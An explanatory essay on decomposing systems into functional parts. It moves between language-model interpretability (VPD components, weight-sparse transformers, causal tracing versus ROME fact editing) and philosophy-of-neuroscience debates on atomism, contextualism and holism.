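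The larger circuit may instead include too many components. With only one prompt, sharing r across texts can't stop the opposing program from exploiting interference specific to that prompt. Some of the 150 components may be there because they help the circuit withstand this attack, even if they contribute little to a normal run.

Of the 150 components, 95, including those that respond to the verb, reappeared at the same positions in the circuit that predicts "his" after "The prince lost". The smallest circuit for "his" again had six components, and when the researchers ran it on the princess sentence, it still predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates a female one.

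Another circuit, with 158 components, closes an angle bracket in a mathematical expression. Removing two of these components from the full model reduced the probability of the closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model's predictions shifted towards other closing marks, such as a round bracket. The model still seemed to detect that something was open, but no longer which kind of bracket. The type of error is therefore more informative about the two components than the size of the drop in probability.

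### Editing a component

If the description of a component is right, a researcher should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component that activates on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They kept its reading direction and changed its writing direction to promote the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text.

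As a comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same weight matrix on examples of the desired behaviour. With 947 examples, the training caused fewer side effects than the edit by hand. With 10 examples, it did better on text near emoticons but worse on text in general. They acknowledge that they picked emoticons because the model had a few components devoted to them. The experiment shows that a description of one component can guide a successful change, but not how often this would work.

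### Building separable parts into a model

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new transformers instead of decomposing a finished model. They forced nearly all the weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

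These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss, and many of their neurons corresponded to simple concepts. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that separate wiring reliably produces separate functions only when connections are very scarce.

At a fixed size, a model with fewer non-zero weights predicts text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimate that a model whose weights are mostly zero needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of similar ability.

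The pruning replaces all activity outside the circuit with averages, which is again one fixed kind of removal. The princess example suggests that a circuit can pass such a test and still omit parts that affect the intact model's choice, though sparse connections leave fewer routes for those effects. Even a complete account of a sparse model would not explain the ordinary models that people use.

### Whether the components are the network's own

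If a decomposition passed every reasonable removal test, a researcher would know which components the model can do without on the inputs tested, but not whether the components are the network's own mechanisms. In the example with A and B, the same matrix splits differently for different inputs, and each split is correct for its own inputs. A model's training data may be the natural choice of inputs, since training shaped the weights to suit them, but the resulting parts may not stay separate on very different text.

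One way to test the stronger claim is to run a method several times and compare the results. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from different random starting points and matched each component with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions, 0.52 for reading directions and only 0.28 for whole components. Whole untrained components scored 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance, but most components don't reappear in the same form. Latents from transcoders trained in the usual way agreed better, at 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones.

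VPD may not have found the best decomposition yet. Bushnaq and colleagues also consider it quite possible that a network has many equally good decompositions. If so, none of them would be the network's own set of parts, although all of them might correctly predict the effects of removing or editing a component. Comparing those predictions across runs would be more informative than comparing directions alone.

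A list of components is also an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't show when each one is necessary. In VPD, a separate transformer estimates this from the model's activity. It has about 540 million weights, based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Their circuit diagrams are incomplete too. They show how strongly one component influences another on a particular prompt, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone.

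## Atomism, contextualism and holism: when a part explains behaviour

A researcher using the components that VPD finds also needs to know when each one matters. Similarly, a description of the crab neuron LPG is accurate only if it specifies the chemical conditions under which it applies. Philosophers of science disagree about whether researchers can still explain a system through its parts when the parts' functions need so many qualifications.

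### A function that belongs to the part

In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston calls the most demanding view of decomposition "atomism". Atomism holds that a researcher can specify a part's function with limited reference to the rest of the system. It also holds that these functions explain what the whole system does, and never the reverse, so research should begin with isolated parts.

An atomist can admit that a muscle fibre moves a hand only if a nerve activates the fibre and the hand is attached. For atomism to hold, such background conditions may affect whether the fibre performs its function, but not what that function is. Each part therefore has one function or very few, and a system can do something new only by combining the same functions differently. If atomism is true of a system, researchers can learn the functions once and use them to explain all its behaviour.

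Atomism fits the transistors in the game console, which follow the same rule in every game, but not LPG, which generates a slow rhythm in one chemical state and not in another.

### Functions that depend on context

Burnston defends contextualism, which gives up both of the atomist's claims. On this view, researchers can decompose a brain if they can say what each area does within a given context, and if the areas differ in how their functions vary across contexts.

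His main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that textbooks describe as processing motion. Activity in MT also predicts animals' judgements of depth, and stimulating MT electrically can alter those judgements. Because 94 percent of its cells respond to both motion and depth, dividing MT into motion cells and depth cells can't save the one-function view. A vaguer label such as "processes visual information" would cover both functions, but it would also cover most of the neighbouring areas.

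An atomist might instead look for one computation that MT performs on any kind of input. Burnston (2016), in *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, replies that modellers have produced several models of different aspects of MT rather than agreeing on one computation. He adds that a very general model doesn't by itself predict what MT does in any particular context.

Many areas of cortex serve several tasks, as MT does. Burnston cites Michael Anderson's 2010 review of brain-imaging studies, which found that the average area of cortex takes part in at least nine types of task. Anderson attributes this to what he calls neural reuse, in which brains put existing circuits to new uses.

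Neural reuse is strong evidence against naming an area after one task, but it doesn't refute atomism, because a part used in many tasks can do the same thing in each, as a transistor does in different games. In 2010 Anderson himself defined a circuit's function as the single, fairly simple thing it does for every larger network that includes it, though he later softened this view. The figure of nine also depends on how researchers sort tasks into types, and brain imaging shows where activity changes, not what that activity contributes. MT is better evidence against atomism, because researchers have found two kinds of information in the same cells there and altered behaviour by stimulating those cells.

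### One group of cells and two tasks

To explain how an area could change its function, Burnston suggests multiplexing, in which a background rhythm determines what a cell's pulses contribute. The rhythm is part of the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of a patch of tissue containing roughly 10,000 neurons.

For example, suppose a cell fires equally often for light and dark images, so its firing rate doesn't distinguish them. If its pulses come at the peak of a slow wave for dark images and at the trough for light ones, cells that follow the same wave can still respond differently to the two.

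Canolty and colleagues looked for such a change in the motor cortex of monkeys. The monkeys sometimes reached for a target and sometimes moved a computer cursor through electrodes that recorded from the same cells. The researchers compared each cell's pulses with the beta rhythm (12 to 30 cycles per second). A cell's pulses were related to the rhythm differently in the two tasks, and each pattern reappeared whenever the monkey returned to that task.

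Burnston concludes that the same cells have two functions, each definite within its context. The recordings show that the cells' activity changes in an orderly way. But in the cursor task, the cells move the cursor because the experimenters connected them to it, so the experiment partly created this function. "Moves the cursor", like "starts Donkey Kong", also names a task rather than the operation the cells perform.

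The recordings also don't show that the rhythm causes the change. Burnston acknowledges that most of this evidence is correlational, but cites some experiments that interfered with rhythms. In one, researchers used light to disrupt the synchrony between the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of mice, and the mice became worse at storing memories. This suggests that the synchrony matters, although the light might also have had other effects.

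### Does strong interaction defeat decomposition?

Holists think that some systems are too interconnected for any such division. Silberstein and Chemero argue that either mechanistic explanation must be broadened to include cases where decomposition or localisation fails, or those cases are counterexamples to it. A follow-up to their paper argues that these failures result from context and constraints from the whole system, and are not an artefact of network methods. *Naturalising Agent Causation* goes further, arguing that dividing the brain's decision-making into independent, machine-like parts entirely misses the nature of the process.

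The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa gives a more precise version in *Emergence in the brain, Part I*, which summarizes an argument from his book *The Entangled Brain*. Suppose a mental process F depends on brain regions R₁ to Rₙ, and researchers know what each region does, f₁ to fₙ. In a nearly decomposable system, they can work out F from this list. Pessoa calls F emergent when they can't. His example is the unlearning of fear, as when an animal stops fearing a light that no longer comes before a shock. Researchers might study every region involved, one at a time, and still not discover how the regions produce this change together.

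For example, suppose a system's output is A × B, where A and B are the activities of two parts. If an experimenter silences either part and varies the other, the output stays at zero, so neither part seems to do anything. But raising A by 1 raises the output by 2 when B is 2, and lowers it by 1 when B is −1.

A's effect therefore depends entirely on B, and F is emergent in Pessoa's sense. But an experimenter who varied A and B together could discover the rule and predict the output for any pair of values. Decomposition therefore still works here, even though studying the parts in isolation does not.

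Burnston makes the same point about holist arguments in general. Holists assume that a system is decomposable only if atomism is true of it, then show that interaction and context refute atomism. It doesn't follow that the system can't be decomposed if contextualist decomposition is possible. This objection seems right, but it shows only that complexity doesn't rule out decomposition. Researchers still have to find a decomposition in each case, and they could never test every combination of a hundred interacting regions. Pessoa's advice to record from many regions at once and study what they do collectively is sensible even for someone who rejects holism.

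The disagreement is also partly about words. Silberstein and Chemero offer the option of broadening what counts as mechanistic explanation, and contextualism is arguably one way to do that. But Burnston can't broaden it indefinitely, because he agrees with his opponents in a later paper, *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, that mechanistic explanation requires decomposition and localisation.

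### One function for every context?

Contextualism could make functions too easy to assign. If an area may do something new in every context, a researcher might end up with a list of past observations and no basis for predicting what the area will do in the next context.

Burnston proposes that researchers should find out which changes of context alter a function. MT, for example, represents depth whether an object is moving or still, so its role in depth perception holds in both contexts. Researchers can also use a known function to form a provisional expectation about a new context, and then test it.

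A contextual description works when researchers can identify the context before they see the result. For example, an experimenter can check whether Gly1-SIFamide is present before recording from LPG. This works much less well for the Donkey Kong transistor, whose label describes a definite function in one game but doesn't generalise to others. Contextualism alone doesn't exclude such labels, so a useful contextual description must also name an operation, such as passing on a carry, whose effects researchers can predict in untested cases.

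Another objection is that it may be unclear where the context ends. If a mechanism works only because of some outside influence, a researcher can count that influence as part of the mechanism. But the influence has its own causes, and the researcher could keep adding causes until the mechanism includes the whole system and its history.

Burnston accepts that this could happen in a sufficiently integrated system, and that only research can show whether it does. He suggests that brains may have natural stopping points. For instance, periods of weak beta rhythm in the monkeys' motor cortex might end one pattern of activity and prepare the cells for the next task. This is speculative, but it indicates what researchers would have to find.

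### Explanations without parts

Some holists prefer explanations that refer to a network's overall structure or dynamics. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf, whose argument Burnston examines, gives the example of disease. A disease spreads quickly through a population if people's contacts form tight clusters but only a few steps separate any two people. This pattern of contacts explains the speed without assigning a special function to anyone. Rathkopf thinks that large interactive systems need this kind of explanation instead of one that breaks them into parts.

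Bechtel argues the opposite, that decomposition provides the foundation for analysing a system's dynamics. The model of the finch's HVC supports him. Its equation describes how voltage changes over time, but each term refers to something physical, such as the current from Nif. Without knowing the parts, nobody could have written the equation or predicted what would happen when the Nif term disappeared.

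The networks trained on 15 tasks are a harder case for Bechtel. The position of the whole population's activity on a ring stores a direction, so this part of the explanation doesn't assign a function to any single unit. However, the researchers needed smaller parts to explain why silencing one cluster impaired the response but not the memory. A dynamical explanation of normal behaviour can therefore leave out the functions of individual units, but explaining the effects of local damage usually requires knowing what the damaged units contributed.

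Researchers can also use measures of a whole network to form hypotheses about its parts. In studies by Watrous, Ekstrom and colleagues, people drove a virtual passenger between shops and later recalled either which shops were closer together or the order of their visits. The same three broad regions synchronised in both tasks, at 1 to 4 cycles per second for distance and 7 to 10 for order. One of these regions, the medial temporal lobe, was the most connected in both tasks, so the researchers proposed that it coordinates the others.

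Burnston uses this study against Rathkopf because its network measure led to a functional decomposition. The study succeeds as a reply to the claim that the two approaches exclude each other. It is weaker evidence for the proposed function, because a region that merely responded to many others could also be highly connected.

### What each kind of evidence supports

A contextualist still needs to know when an experiment has established a part's function. Hu and colleagues propose principles for deciding this, drawn from the histories of neuroscience and interpretability. The table presents these principles as claims of increasing strength.

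| Claim | Supporting evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A part represents some information | Someone can read the information from its activity | Whether the system uses it |
| The system uses the information | Changing the information changes later activity or behaviour as expected | What the part does with it |
| The part is causally relevant | Altering the part changes the behaviour | Whether other parts' reactions produced the change |
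| The part has a particular causal role | Effects appear where and when that role predicts, and rival accounts predict something else | How the role depends on other parts |
| The parts have a particular organisation | Several interventions distinguish the possible dependencies | Whether the organisation is the same in other conditions or networks |

Researchers can easily mistake information that a system represents for information that it uses. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could read an object's category from activity in many visual areas, but only some of these representations predicted how people categorised it. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their tasks don't require. A researcher who finds such information in a part has shown that it is available to the rest of the system, but hasn't yet shown what effects it has.

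Showing that a part is causally relevant is a similarly limited result. Silencing Nif ruined the finch's song but didn't show whether Nif's role was permissive or instructive. The lesions were more informative, because the two roles would lead to different outcomes once HVC regained its activity.

Knowing what each part does doesn't show how the parts depend on one another. To find this out in the mice that planned a lick to the left or right, researchers had to compare the effects of silencing one hemisphere, silencing both, and cutting the connection between them.

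Every row also depends on the measurement method. Hu and colleagues point out that activation patching can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output. Their principles therefore can't conclusively establish a part's function. They are most useful for identifying which step of an argument lacks evidence.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Experiments on editing facts in a model show how easily researchers can take evidence for one claim as evidence for another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that if a model stores the location of the Space Needle in certain weights, those weights are the best place to change its answer.

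They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, here "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Then the researcher restores the normal activity at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

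In their example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect at those layers would be (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then replaced each right answer with a false one using ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to the weights of one MLP block. They repeated the edit at different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

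Larger tracing effects did not go with more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These figures alone could exaggerate the failure, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

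Causal tracing helped most when the researchers edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. This is the editing task most similar to tracing, and it has little practical use.

### Why a distant edit can work

The residual stream may explain how an edit can succeed far from the place where tracing finds a fact. Suppose layer 12 contributes 5 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 that ends up adding 9 to the logit of "Paris" could change the answer while leaving layer 12 unchanged, so it would override the stored fact without removing it.

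Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some of them happen to do so. They find this puzzling, because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers severely damages a model. They haven't tested the explanation.

They conclude that tracing and editing address different questions: where activity carries a fact during a run, and which weights someone can change to alter the output. Tracing can be accurate about the first. It also gave some useful guidance for editing by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

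Researchers often check a localisation by editing the part where they located the behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A change isn't enough to confirm the localisation, because the same edit might have worked just as well elsewhere, so they also need to try editing other parts.

Tracing and editing also agree only partly in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in several steps. In both kinds, tracing results averaged over many facts pointed to early and middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with that region but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by measuring edits directly. Tracing can identify a broad region that is useful on average, even if it doesn't show which layer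 to edit for a particular fact.

Edits at the shared location also didn't work equally well in both kinds of model. One-token answers were easy to change in both, but edits with longer answers failed much more often in the models that fill in masks. These models fill in a long answer gradually, so some of its words are present while others are still masked, but the original method had optimised the edit only for a fully masked answer. Optimising it for the partly masked states as well restored much of the performance.

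Even the traced location can vary with the wording of the prompt. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing places the answer "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Other facts showed similar shifts, usually within the same general region. These are only a few examples from a tool demonstration, but they make it doubtful that a fact has a single fixed layer.

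"Knowledge is localised" can therefore mean at least three things:

- Someone can read the knowledge from the activity of a few units.
- Intervening on a few units changes whether the model expresses it.
- Changing a small set of weights can change it without damaging much else.

Causal tracing is evidence for the second claim, and ROME is evidence for the third. Neither result shows that the knowledge exists only where the researchers looked. Each claim also depends on the choice of units, since information spread over thousands of neurons may occupy only a few directions in activation space.

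### Is there one right set of parts?

Many interpretability researchers hope to find the parts a network really has. Williams and colleagues quote descriptions of the field's goal as finding "the true, disentangled features" and carving networks "at their joints". For researchers with this goal, it is a serious problem that larger autoencoders split one feature into several, because at most one autoencoder's list of features could be right.

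Williams and colleagues reply that other sciences rarely have one privileged level of description. A neuron's firing is a simple step in an explanation of a brain circuit, but it is itself explained by ion channels. Neither explanation is more mechanistic. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and intervene for a particular purpose.

This is a good reason to accept explanations at different levels, but it doesn't make the practitioners' worry mistaken. If a model represents colour and shape separately, as in the earlier example, "blue square" is the wrong unit for predicting what removing part of the model will do, whatever the researcher's purpose. Several decompositions may be acceptable, but experiments can reject others.

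Philosophers also disagree about how separable and specialised parts must be for an explanation to count as mechanistic. Burnston quotes Daniel Weiskopf, who thinks that an explanation becomes less mechanistic as its parts become harder to separate without losing their functions, and that assigning several functions to one part violates the specialisation that mechanism requires. By this standard, the crab's stomach circuit would be a doubtful case of a mechanism. But researchers can silence particular neurons in it and predict which rhythm will disappear, which fits Burnston's looser standard better.
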